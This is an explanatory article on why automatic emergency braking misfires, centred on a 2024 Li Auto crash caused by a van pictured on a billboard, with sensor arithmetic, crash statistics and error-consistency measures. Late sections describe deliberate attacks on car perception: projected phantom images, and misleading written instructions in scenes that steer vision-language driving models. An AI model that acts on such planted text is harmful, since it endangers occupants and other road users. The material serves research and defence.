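# Errors that driving software makes and skilled drivers do not: false emergency braking and other cases

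## How a car decides to brake, and how it can be wrong

Many new cars have software that can apply the brakes without the driver. Cameras and radar measure the road ahead. Neural networks, which are programs trained on large numbers of labelled examples, interpret the camera images, and other software uses the results to command the brakes. This takes a fraction of a second and prevents many crashes, but the software also makes errors that a competent driver would not. Cars have braked hard on open road with nothing ahead, and in 2024 a Li Auto car braked for a truck printed on a billboard. Other cars have driven into large, plainly visible vehicles stopped in their lane.

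Press reports often mix up the functions that can slow a car. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road at all times and brakes hard by itself when it predicts an imminent collision. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the official US description of AEB, which also includes adding force when the driver brakes too weakly. Forward collision warning, which usually comes with AEB, only alerts the driver.

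Adaptive cruise control is a convenience function that the driver switches on to hold a set speed and slow for traffic ahead. Tesla's owner's manual states that the company's version "is not a collision warning or avoidance system". Drivers use the term phantom braking both when adaptive cruise control slows for no reason and when the car makes a needless emergency stop, but these are different functions, and cruise control usually brakes with less force.

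Driver assistance requires a person to supervise at all times. Under NHTSA's levels of automation, that person remains responsible even while the car steers, accelerates and brakes together. An automated driving system drives without a supervising person. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) fits neither category well because it acts only for an event and then stops. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, excludes such functions from its definition of driving automation because they do not change the driver's role.

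### From sensor reading to brake command

Take a car at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) coming up behind a truck at 36 km/h (10 metres a second).

The radar picks up the truck first. It sends out radio waves and times the echoes, which gives the distance and the angle. When the gap is closing, the echo also shifts in frequency (the Doppler effect), which gives the relative speed directly. One truck returns several echoes. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how software groups the echoes that belong together, predicts where the group should be at the next reading, and matches the new echoes to that prediction. This process, called tracking, removes many stray echoes, because noise rarely appears in the predicted place several times in a row. It also takes time. Three readings at 20 a second take about 0.15 seconds,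 in which the car covers 4.5 metres.

A neural network processes the camera pictures. Engineers train it on pictures in which people have marked the vehicles and pedestrians, using a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the marks. On the road, the network draws boxes around the objects it detects and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score reflects how closely the object resembles the training examples, not a measured probability that a truck is there, so an odd-looking truck can get a low score.

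Sensor fusion combines the two sets of results into one estimate of what is ahead. The software also needs the car's own path, which it can estimate from the steering, the car's rotation and the lane markings. Small errors in the estimated path matter. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the road 80 metres ahead is about 6.4 metres, or nearly two lane widths, to the side of where the car is pointing. A sign on the outside of the bend can therefore be directly ahead of the car, and a stopped car in the lane can appear to be off the road.

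If the truck is in the path, the software computes time to collision, the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 60 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres a second, that is 3 seconds. Braking at a constant rate *a* removes a closing speed *v* over a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so the brakes must come on before the time to collision falls below *v*/2*a*. On a dry road, where *a* is around 8 metres per second squared, the limit for this truck is 1.25 seconds, or 25 metres. If the truck is stationary, the closing speed is the car's full 30 metres a second, and the limit is 1.9 seconds, or 56 metres. On snow, where *a* is 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 5 seconds even for the moving truck. At high speed or on a slippery road, the software therefore has to decide while the object is still far away and small in the picture.

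The last step is a comparison with a threshold, followed by the command to the brakes. Production systems usually act in stages. Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* lists a visual or audible warning, a light pre-charge of the brakes, and automatic braking if the driver does not respond. In many cars, the driver can cancel the intervention by steering or pressing the accelerator. A May 2026 review of 11 carmakers, reported in Collision Repair Mag's *ADAS Insights*, showed that systems with the same name can use very different technology.

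Carmakers seldom publish their thresholds, but Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, published every step of a working system that they built on a golf cart. Their radar follows objects up to 25 metres ahead and confirms a track after three consecutive readings. The software then cuts out the patch of the camera picture where the radar places the object and measures what share of its pixels lie on an edge, meaning a sharp change in brightness. The cart brakes if three conditions hold together:

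- at least 2.5% of the pixels in the patch lie on an edge;
- the object is between 3 and 25 metres away;
- time to collision, less a one-second allowance, is under 2.5 seconds.

This design has no neural network, though the engineers note that most deployed systems use one for the camera check. The rest of the chain is much the same as in those systems, and the design has so few rules that it is easy to see where errors enter.

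### What each sensor measures

Radar measures distance and speed well, even in the dark, but it measures shape and height poorly. Scholtes and Eckstein explain that automotive radar covers only a small vertical angle, so the software struggles to tell an overhead bridge from an obstacle on the road. They cite a driving campaign by comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, in which overhead structures triggered two of the ten AEB events where the driver had not intervened. Echoes that bounce off roadside structures before returning can also make the radar detect an object where there is none, and a dip in the road can make it detect the road surface as an object.

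A camera records texture, colour, lettering and brake lights, so it is the best sensor for identifying objects. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it, for example from an object's apparent size. Apparent size can be misleading, because a 1.5-metre picture of a truck at 40 metres fills as much of the image as a 3-metre truck at 80 metres. Glare, darkness, dirt and fog also degrade the image.

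Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional map of points. It measures shape and height directly, day or night, so it can tell a bridge from a truck far better than ordinary radar can. Rain, spray and fog scatter the pulses, the points thin out with distance, and many units need successive scans to work out speed. Lidar has also cost more than cameras and radar, and many cars with automatic emergency braking don't have it.

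Many systems discount stationary objects because radar measures height and angle poorly. Signs, barriers, bridges and parked cars all approach a moving car at the car's own speed, and a radar with coarse angular resolution cannot reliably distinguish which of them are in the lane. A car that braked for all of them would be undriveable, so designers give these echoes little weight unless the camera confirms them. A moving vehicle stands out because its speed differs from that of the background. According to *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018), many cruise control systems of that time slowed for a moving car ahead but made no attempt to avoid a parked one.

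This kind of design led to a crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018. *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on it. A Tesla Model S was following another vehicle at about 21 mph with adaptive cruise control and automatic steering on. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front changed lanes. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead. With no vehicle to follow, the cruise control accelerated the car towards its set speed of 80 mph. The system detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning, but AEB never activated, and the car hit the truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt.

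At 31 mph, a car must start braking at a time to collision of roughly 0.9 seconds to stop fully, so braking at 0.49 seconds could only have made the crash less severe. Tesla told the investigators that its AEB needed agreement between radar and camera, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. An attentive driver would have had three seconds to react to a large red truck with flashing lights. This driver said he never saw it. The NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance on the system, and to a design that let him disengage from driving.

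### The threshold and its price

A false activation is braking when no hazard exists, and a missed detection is a failure to respond to a real hazard. Both can happen when every part is working. For example, a car can detect a real echo from a bridge but misjudge the bridge's height and brake for it.

The decision threshold is the level of evidence at which the system acts. Raising it reduces false activations but increases missed detections. Akula and colleagues measured this tradeoff for their camera check on 317 image patches, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. Some of the counts below are calculated from the precision and recall figures they report.

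| Share of edge pixels required | Obstacles missed (of 159) | Empty patches passed (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 143 |
| 2.5% (used on the cart) | 1 | 80 |
| 5% | 28 | 27 |
| 8% | 29 | 24 |
| 15% | 85 | 5 |

The engineers chose 2.5% because a miss is worse than a needless stop. On the road, the cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three staged runs where the object stood outside its path. Evening light made the check less reliable because street lamps and reflections create edges, and nearly three quarters of the patches that passed in the evening held no obstacle. The test was small and one person labelled the pictures, but any detector of this kind would produce the same pattern of results.

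Half of those patches contained an obstacle. Emergencies are much rarer on real roads, so even a very accurate detector can be wrong more than half the times it brakes. Suppose a car meets 100 candidate objects per kilometre (signs, parked cars, shadows, bridges) and the software wrongly brakes for one in 10 million. That makes one false brake per 100,000 km. Suppose real emergencies are equally rare, and the system catches 90% of them. Over 100,000 km it brakes correctly 0.9 times on average and wrongly once, so only about 47% of its activations (0.9 out of 1.9) are justified.

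A stricter threshold might cut false activations to a fifth of their previous number and catch only 70% of emergencies. Then 78% of activations (0.7 out of 0.9) would be justified, and drivers would trust the system more, but it would miss three emergencies in ten instead of one.

The better setting depends on how much harm each error does. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, braking is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false brake. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the software should brake at any *p* above 1/21, a little under 5%. A well-set system may therefore brake for false hazards more often than for real ones. But the harm of a false brake is small on an empty road and large with a heavy truck close behind, and it grows if annoyed drivers switch the function off.

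Requiring two sensors to agree is one way to reduce errors to one in 10 million. If radar alone misjudges one candidate in 10,000 and the camera one in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both misjudge the same candidate once in 10 million. But both sensors must also detect a real hazard before the car brakes, so if each catches 95% of hazards, the pair catches about 90%. Braking when either sensor detects a hazard would catch nearly all of them, but would cause a false brake about every 9 km.

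The weak assumption is that the radar and camera err independently. A metal bridge that casts a dark shadow on the road may produce a strong radar echo and a dark shape in the camera image at the same spot. If the camera errs on one in 100 of the radar's false targets instead of one in 1,000, false braking becomes ten times as frequent.

Timing involves the same trade-off. *Numerical Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking System for Rear-End Collisions* describes a computer simulation of AEB for electric bicycles in which moving the trigger from a time to collision of 1 second to 3 seconds cut collisions from 135 to 5, with nearly all of the gain reached by 2 seconds. In a car, a 3-second trigger would be a nuisance. A driver approaching a queue at 50 km/h is 3 seconds away from it at 42 metres, which leaves ample room for a gentle stop, so hard braking at that point would be unnecessary.

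False activations are rare for any one driver but common across a carmaker's fleet. If they happen once every 100,000 km, a person who drives 15,000 km a year would experience one in about seven years. A million such cars would have 150,000 a year.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

The best recent measurements come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for the nonprofit MITRE to analyze. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million US vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle in front 49.1% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval 48.5 to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal one. PARTS suggests that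 the most severe crashes more often involve high speed or an impaired driver, which AEB does not address well. The systems are improving, with an overall reduction of 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% for 2021 to 2023.

Pedestrian AEB has a much smaller effect. Injury crashes in which a single car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle fell by 8.5% (interval 3.6 to 13.2%).

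PARTS did not know how far each car had driven, so it estimated exposure to traffic from how often cars were hit from behind, since a car's own AEB should have little effect on that. If cars without AEB hit another car from behind 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. The real calculation also adjusts for driver age, weather, road type and other factors. The data show whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the AEB was on, and they do not separate camera-only systems from those with radar.

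False braking could make this method overstate the benefit of AEB, because cars that stopped for no reason would be hit from behind more often. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked for this using actual mileage for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups. It found a 50% reduction (47 to 53%) in crashes where the car with AEB struck the vehicle ahead. Cars with AEB were also struck from behind about 6% less often than cars without it, though a more cautious version of the calculation gave an interval that included zero. So there is no sign that false braking causes enough rear-end crashes to show up in the total. It could still cause a small number, and because the average covers many models, it might not reveal a problem in one of them.

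Many crashes still happen in cars with AEB. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) covers 495,253 front-to-rear crashes and found that cars with AEB made up more than their usual share of the striking cars when the driver was older, the road curved, or the surface was wintry. PARTS suggests looking for weaknesses in these conditions but did not measure AEB's effectiveness in them. Trouble on curves and ice would be expected, because curves make the car's path harder to estimate and ice lengthens its braking distance.

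### Error profile and reference driver

All these percentages compare cars with AEB to cars without it, driven by ordinary people who text, get tired and look away. AEB can halve these drivers' rear-end crashes and still make errors that none of them would make. Judging those errors requires comparing the system with a reference driver, an attentive and competent human. The Culver City driver was not watching the road, so a system could be much better than he was and still fall far short of a reference driver.

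The comparison also needs to cover the kinds of errors, not just their rate. If two systems each miss one hazard in a hundred, one might miss dim, distant objects in heavy rain, which people miss too, so a person supervising that car can guess when to be careful. The other might miss every trailer of a certain shape that stands across the lane in full daylight, so it will fail when the road looks easy.

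A system's error profile describes which inputs it fails on, how severe its errors are, how confident it is when wrong, and whether copies of it fail on the same inputs. An error might cause a light touch of the brakes or an emergency stop in the fast lane. Confidence matters because a wrong detection with a score of 0.99 passes any threshold low enough to keep the system useful, so adjusting the threshold will not remove it. Two attentive drivers who pass the same odd shadow will rarely both misread it, but a thousand cars with identical software and sensors may well brake for it one after another.

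## A Li Auto car brakes for a truck on a billboard, 2024

In May 2024 a video spread on Chinese social media of a Li Auto L9, a large SUV, braking hard and stopping on an open expressway. The car behind ran into it. The L9's owner, from Xiangyang in Hubei province, had driver assistance switched on. An advertisement high above the road ahead showed small Wuling goods vehicles, which English-language outlets mostly called vans. Haixia Dushi Bao's newspaper article *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024) reports that two airbags went off and that the owner had slight injuries to the hand and face. Carscoops' *Chinese SUV Duped By Billboard Brakes For Fake Crash, Causes Real Accident* gives the speed as 77 km/h and the road as the G70 Expressway.

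The traffic police held the L9's owner fully responsible. *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says* (Wu, 2024) reports that Li Auto then investigated and traced the braking to its own software, which had mistaken the truck in the picture for a real one parked ahead. The police finding concerns legal responsibility, so it does not conflict with Li Auto's finding about the technical cause. Li Auto's customer service said the function was only driver assistance and that the driver has to supervise it. Neither article gives the officers' reasoning.

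In practice a supervising driver could have done little. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car stops from 77 km/h in 2.7 seconds and 29 metres. The owner would have had to notice the braking, realise that it was needless and override it within about a second. If both cars brake equally hard, the car behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts, which is 32 metres for a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Drivers often follow more closely than that and usually avoid a collision because they can see traffic further ahead slowing, but in this case no traffic was slowing.

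The owner asked for 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) and Li Auto offered 4,000. A company representative said that the system "mistakenly identified an advertisement image as a vehicle" and promised better software. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* reports that the promise was to improve the AEB software, and the owner also blamed AEB. AEB was therefore probably the cause, though the cruise function can also brake the car.

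### The car had no lidar

Several English-language outlets made the crash look stranger than it was. Carscoops and The Autopian both said the car had lidar, and CarExpert's *Active safety system mistakes billboard for reality and this is the result* also attributed the detection of the two vans to it. That would be hard to explain, because lidar measures shape and the billboard was a flat panel several metres above the road.

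Li Auto's customer service told Chinese reporters that the car was an L9 Pro, which detects obstacles with cameras and millimetre-wave radar, the ordinary radar in cars. TechNode's *Li Auto launches cheaper Pro version of L9 crossover* (2023), published at the launch nine months before the crash reports, confirms this. The Pro cost 30,000 yuan less than the Max version, partly because Li Auto left out the lidar. The company also cut the number of 8-megapixel cameras from six to one, added four 2-megapixel cameras, and replaced two Nvidia processors with a Journey 5 chip from the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics.

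The English-language writers probably relied on descriptions of the original 2022 L9, which had lidar and was the subject of NVIDIA's *Family Style*. According to a picture caption in The Autopian's own article, cheaper versions don't have lidar. The crashed car therefore almost certainly had none, so the crash is not evidence that lidar can mistake a picture for a van.

Lidar might not have prevented the crash. In March 2023 an L9 owner filmed the car's display showing pedestrians in an empty cemetery. Li Auto replied that its Max models combine lidar with cameras and may still show "abnormalities in certain scenarios", according to Pandaily's *Li Auto Responds to the Vehicle Detects Pedestrians in Unmanned Cemetery*. The Pro was not yet on sale, so the owner's car had lidar. The error only appeared on the display, though, and nobody reported that the car braked.

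### From a picture of a van to a van in the lane

The L9's cameras presumably recorded the billboard correctly. The software then made two errors, labelling the picture as a vehicle and placing that vehicle on the road.

The label is easy to understand because engineers train a detector on images of vans, and a photograph of a van closely resembles them. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) showed that two standard detectors labelled people in a billboard advertisement and a bus advertisement as pedestrians. An advertiser's photograph is also sharp and well lit, so the detector can give it a score high enough to pass the decision threshold. Tracking won't remove it either, because it appears in frame after frame.

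Placing the van requires a distance. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, set out two ways to infer it from a single image. Let *f* be the camera's focal length in pixels. If an object has a true height *H* and appears *h* pixels tall, its distance is

*Z* = *fH*/*h*.

This works only if the software knows or assumes the true height. The other method uses the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is *Y* metres above a flat road and that point appears *y* pixels below the horizon, then

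*Z* = *fY*/*y*.

This needs no knowledge of the object, but it assumes that the object is standing on the road.

Nobody has published the billboard's dimensions or how the software works, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a van is printed 3.8 metres tall on a panel 80 metres ahead, the van appears 47.5 pixels tall in the image. Real vans of this sort are about 1.9 metres tall, and software that assumes this height will compute a distance of 1,000 × 1.9 / 47.5 = 40 metres, half the true distance.

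At 77 km/h, or 21.4 metres a second, the car would reach the panel in 3.7 seconds. If the software treats the van as parked and uses the car's own speed as the closing speed, it calculates a time to collision of 1.9 seconds. To stop in time on a dry road, the car has to brake hard about 1.3 seconds before the calculated collision, so it would start an emergency stop 57 metres from the billboard.

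The estimated time halves only under that assumption. Software can also work out the closing speed from how fast the image grows, and then the errors in distance and speed cancel. Half a second later the printed van is 54.8 pixels tall, while a real van parked 40 metres away would have been 64.8 pixels tall. The image of a real van 40 metres ahead, driving at half the car's speed, would grow exactly as fast as the printed van's. The time to collision with such a van is 3.7 seconds, which calls for gentle braking at most.

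| | Printed van, 3.8 m tall, 80 m away | Real van, 1.9 m tall, parked 40 m away | Real van, 1.9 m tall, 40 m away, moving at half the car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the image (pixels) | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Height half a second later | 54.8 | 64.8 | 54.8 |
| Lower edge | 57.5 above the horizon | 35 below | 35 below |
| Time until the car reaches it | 3.7 s | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |

Radar may have made things worse. According to CarExpert, the car stopped under a bridge. The bridge, the panel and its frame could all return stationary echoes from straight ahead. If the system needed the camera to confirm them, the picture of the truck would have done so. This is a guess, but it fits a car that had only radar and cameras.

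Software that ignored height would falsely brake for the panel even if it correctly estimated the distance as 80 metres, but it would brake later, about 29 metres away.

### Where the wheels are

A driver sees at once that the vans are hanging in the air. The last two rows of the table show how the printed van differs from a real one. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the printed van's lower edge is 6 metres above the road, that edge appears 57.5 pixels above the horizon. A real van parked 40 metres away has its wheels 35 pixels below the horizon, and no point on a flat road can appear above the horizon. If the printed van were 40 metres away, it would be floating 3.7 metres off the ground.

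An engineer who develops automated driving likewise told Haixia Dushi Bao that checking the height of an object's ground-contact point would rule out some false detections of this kind.

The check can go wrong when the car pitches, as it can on a bump or under braking. One degree of pitch shifts everything in this image by about 17 pixels. The wheels of a real van 80 metres away are only 17.5 pixels below the horizon, so an uncorrected degree of pitch could put them roughly on the horizon line. The billboard is a much easier case, because pitch would have to be wrong by more than 5 degrees to move a parked van's wheels up to the printed van's lower edge. A real van 40 metres ahead would appear that high only if the road climbed at more than 9%, steeper than engineers normally build expressways.

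So a loose version of the check would have rejected this billboard with little added risk. A strict version that required visible wheels on the road would be riskier, because it would miss some real vans whose wheels were hidden behind a crest, a low wall or another car.

Neural networks can learn a ground-contact rule without anyone programming it. Van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from one image, by pasting cut-out cars into street scenes. The estimated distance changed correctly when they changed both a car's size and its position. Changing only the position made the estimate slightly too long and more variable, and changing only the size had no effect. MonoDepth was using the place where the car met the road, so it would not have made the size error in the example above.

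The network also corrected for only about 70% of a change in camera pitch. It treated a fridge and a dog pasted into images of the road as flat road surface until the researchers drew a shadow under them. The cars in the training images nearly always had a dark edge underneath, and the network needed that edge to detect an obstacle. The researchers tested one network trained on one set of images and did not assume that others work the same way.

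Li Auto's cheaper system also uses a learned network. 42HOW's *Revolutionizing Autonomy*, a trade article on the smaller L8 Pro, which has the same Journey 5 chip, describes a network that converts camera images into a bird's-eye-view map of the car's surroundings. Li Auto has not published which cues that network uses to judge distance, or how it handles an object whose lower edge is in the sky.

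### Newer depth networks and a second camera

Depth networks have improved a great deal since 2019, but they still make errors on pictures. For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues collected almost 3,000 scenes containing printed pictures, wall and floor paintings, video screens, holograms and mirrors. Leading single-camera models gave wrong depths for the pictures and the replayed videos. The researchers had used one of these models, Depth Anything V2, to help label their training data, and found its output "completely wrong" in the illusion regions. They had to correct those regions by assuming that each picture was on the same plane as the surface around it.

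Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, tested how much a model's depth estimates depend on the surroundings. They collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements, about 8% of them billboard-like, and cropped each one so that the illusion filled more of the image. In one road scene, a model correctly measured the surface as flat from the whole view but produced solid obstacles from the cropped patch alone. All six models they tested produced depth that was not there. On their measure of false relief, where a flat surface should score low, an illusion scored about 861 and a matched ordinary surface about 54. They propose retraining a small part of the network to flatten such regions, using a frozen copy to keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

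The result with cropped images is relevant to cars because a billboard's frame, its posts and the sky around it show that the truck is a picture. A detector that depends mostly on local detail will not use them. *PHANTOM* (2025), a study of distorted flat images that look solid from one viewpoint, similarly found that several detectors concentrated their attention on wheels and rear edges, and that the arrangement of those parts was enough for them to report a vehicle.

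A second camera removes most of the problem. With two cameras 20 centimetres apart, the printed van would shift by 2.5 pixels between the two images, while a real van at 40 metres would shift by 5 pixels, whatever its size. Yao and colleagues found that two-camera matching fails on glass and mirrors, but Nguyen and colleagues interpreted the same results as showing that it works very well on printed pictures, because the texture matches in both views. The engineer quoted by Haixia Dushi Bao was confident that using several cameras would solve the billboard problem, and cited a two-camera system that measures the height of objects above the ground.

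The L9 Pro has ten cameras for driver assistance, but the published descriptions do not show whether the software compared overlapping views. Cameras that point in different directions cannot be matched in this way. Even one camera gets a second viewpoint as the car moves, as the half-second figures in the table show, but this takes time, and the software must determine whether the object is moving.

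### What Li Auto did not publish

Li Auto gave the press a one-sentence explanation of the cause and never published a technical report. Nobody outside the company knows how far away the car was when it began to brake, or what distance, speed and score the software had assigned to the vans. Without the radar data, no one can tell whether the software relied on the camera alone.

The most important missing information is whether other L9 Pros braked at the same billboard, since others must have passed it with the same software. If they all braked, the fault was systematic, and anyone could have reproduced it by driving past again. If only one did, something about that car's approach also mattered, perhaps the light, the lane or the angle. The company's records could probably show which happened.

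Li Auto also did not say whether the promised update would add a height check, retrain the network on advertisements, or raise a threshold.

### Signs, runners and projected images

A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had already stopped for a Burger King logo that the software misidentified as a stop sign. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that nobody was harmed and that Burger King used the event in an advertising campaign.

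In April 2021 Andy Weedman, a Tesla owner, posted videos of a case much closer to the L9's. His Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign, and after a few drives he noticed a billboard there with a large stop sign printed on it. In a follow-up video reported by Futurism, the car slows from 35 mph to a complete stop in the middle of the road. The car made the same error on each pass, whereas a person who misread the billboard once would know better the next day.

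The ground-contact check would not have helped Weedman. Real signs stand on poles or hang from gantries, so their lower edges are often above the horizon. Size and distance are better cues. A 3-metre picture of a sign at 120 metres looks like an ordinary 75-centimetre sign at 30 metres, but as the car approaches, the picture grows more slowly than a real sign would. A map of known stop signs would also help, but it would miss temporary ones. Futurism repeated a warning from the car site Jalopnik that a car trained to ignore signs on billboards might also ignore some real signs.

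The case most similar to the L9's also involved a Li Auto car. In May 2023 an L7, a smaller SUV, made an emergency stop on a national road because its software mistook a billboard picture of the sprinter Su Bingtian for a real person. The software could have made the same size error, since a picture of a runner several metres tall has the same outline as an ordinary person much closer to the car. According to Wu, cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla have had similar accidents, though the article gives no details.

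Researchers had been producing such errors deliberately since 2020. Ben Nassi's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla Model X braked for it. The car also stopped when the group briefly inserted a stop sign into the video on a digital billboard. A Mobileye 630, a windscreen camera that only warns the driver, gave false notifications in similar tests. The group was warning about attackers who might take over a connected billboard. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* summarises the work.

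The group proposed a defence that needs only the camera. Four small neural networks each check one property of a detected object: the light it reflects, its surroundings, its surface or its depth. A further step combines the four results to classify the object as real or not. The L9's vans would probably have failed the surroundings and depth checks. In the group's tests, the defence had a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives.

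Those figures are good but come from a limited test. Zero errors in 3,000 trials, for example, is compatible with a true error rate of one in 1,000, which is far too high for a car on the road. A carmaker would have to test such a filter on an enormous amount of recorded driving before letting it cancel an emergency stop.

Two years later, Nassi and colleagues showed that the Mobileye camera recognised speed-limit signs in the wrong colours, and even signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. They then fixed a printed lottery advertisement to the back of a car. The camera read two numbers on it as speed limits, although they had altered only one. The error with the unaltered number is more relevant to ordinary driving because it did not require an attacker.

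### Whether the error was foreseeable

Engineers could not have predicted that this billboard would stop this car, but by 2024 they had plenty of evidence from which to predict this type of error. After Weedman's videos in 2021, any company whose cars braked on camera evidence had reason to test them against printed images. The 2022 paper listed a picture of an obstacle, such as a car, among the images that could cause sudden braking. Yet even Carscoops, a car news site, wrote that it had never before heard of a billboard confusing a car.

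The case is stronger for Li Auto, since one of its own cars had braked for a billboard a year earlier. The engineer quoted by Haixia Dushi Bao called the L9's error rather elementary but said that such false detections are quite common in driver-assistance systems. Car advertisements are common beside roads, so engineers could have tested the software cheaply on recorded footage of them. Three months after the L7 incident, the company launched the L9 Pro without lidar, the sensor best able to recognise a flat panel. It was therefore relying on cameras and radar in a new model when it already knew of one such failure. This does not prove carelessness, because the company must have designed the car well before the launch, and it is unclear whether the L7 itself had lidar.

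Li Auto has two reasonable defences. The earlier Tesla cases involved signs and a different function, so a company could have treated them as a sign-reading problem. Li Auto may also have fixed the runner case in a way that did not carry over to vans, for example by adding advertisements with people to the training images. That would explain the second failure, but it would also mean that the company had fixed one example and not the general problem, even though the printed runner raised the obvious question of how the software would respond to a printed car.

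A known error can still be hard to remove, and a carmaker can reasonably accept some needless stops, but it should tell drivers that they can happen. Li Auto described the failure as a limit of current sensors, as it had in the cemetery case. That is only partly right, since the company chose which sensors to fit and how the software used them. An expert interviewed by Wu said that carmakers tend to promote what their systems can do, which leads some users to trust the systems too much, and that carmakers should inform drivers of the limits and risks. The L9's owner learned of this limit from the crash and was legally responsible for it.

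### Cars that read what is on the sign

Li Auto has since added lidar to its cheaper system. Horizon Robotics (2025) announced in May that the upgraded version comes with lidar across the L series. Huanqiu's *理想L系列智能焕新版发布* (2025) reports that the system combines lidar with camera data. The benefits it lists include better detection in darkness and glare, and stopping from 120 km/h for a crashed car at night. Neither source mentions billboards, so there is no evidence that the 2024 crash prompted the change. Lidar should still help with billboards, because the laser points from one fall on a single flat surface well above the road.

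The same launch included a plan to give the more expensive system a vision-language-action model in the second half of 2025. Such a model turns camera images and words into driving actions, so a passenger can tell the car what to do. If the model has learned what advertisements are, that knowledge may help it discount a van on a billboard. Yao and colleagues use a vision-language model in a similar way, to judge whether depth estimated from one camera or from two is more reliable for each part of a scene.

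But a model that can read may also act on what it reads. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the words "TURN RIGHT" in three road scenes. In the first, the sign directs the car around a roadblock, and ignoring it could cause a collision. In the second, it belongs to a parking area and is irrelevant to the journey. In the third, someone has put it up to send the car off a cliff. The model has to use the rest of the scene to determine whether the words apply.

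The group tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by placing helpful or misleading text in images and checking whether the models' plans shifted towards what the text said. Many of the models could read the text but acted on it less than 10% of the time. The models with better spatial perception responded to the text more, but followed misleading instructions more readily than useful warnings. Most of the test cases involved editing pictures or handling household objects, and these were general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates cannot be applied to a production car.

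Six existing defences reduced the harm mainly by making the models ignore all text, including warnings. Jalopnik had raised this problem with the printed stop sign. Chang and colleagues got a better result by separating the part of the system that reads the scene from the part that decides, and adding a step between them to judge whether the text should count. This kept more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

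## Experiments that compare human and machine errors

To test whether networks generally make different errors from people, researchers show both the same pictures, have them name the object in each, and check whether they fail on the same ones. A few filmed cases of cars braking for billboards cannot settle the question, because people misread things too and few of their mistakes reach the internet.

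### Counting shared errors

Accuracy alone cannot show whether humans and machines make the same errors, because two observers can each get 90% of the pictures right and fail on completely different ones. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors use to compare two raters. Under this measure, two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

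Accurate observers agree on most pictures by luck. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the agreement expected by chance is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two observers each name 90% of the pictures correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

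Each of these observers makes 10 errors in a set of 100 pictures. If their errors were independent, they would share one on average, and kappa would be 0. At a kappa of 0.44 they share five, and at a kappa of 1 they share all ten. A negative kappa means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same overlap. Copying on 44% of the pictures, for example, would give a kappa of 0.44.

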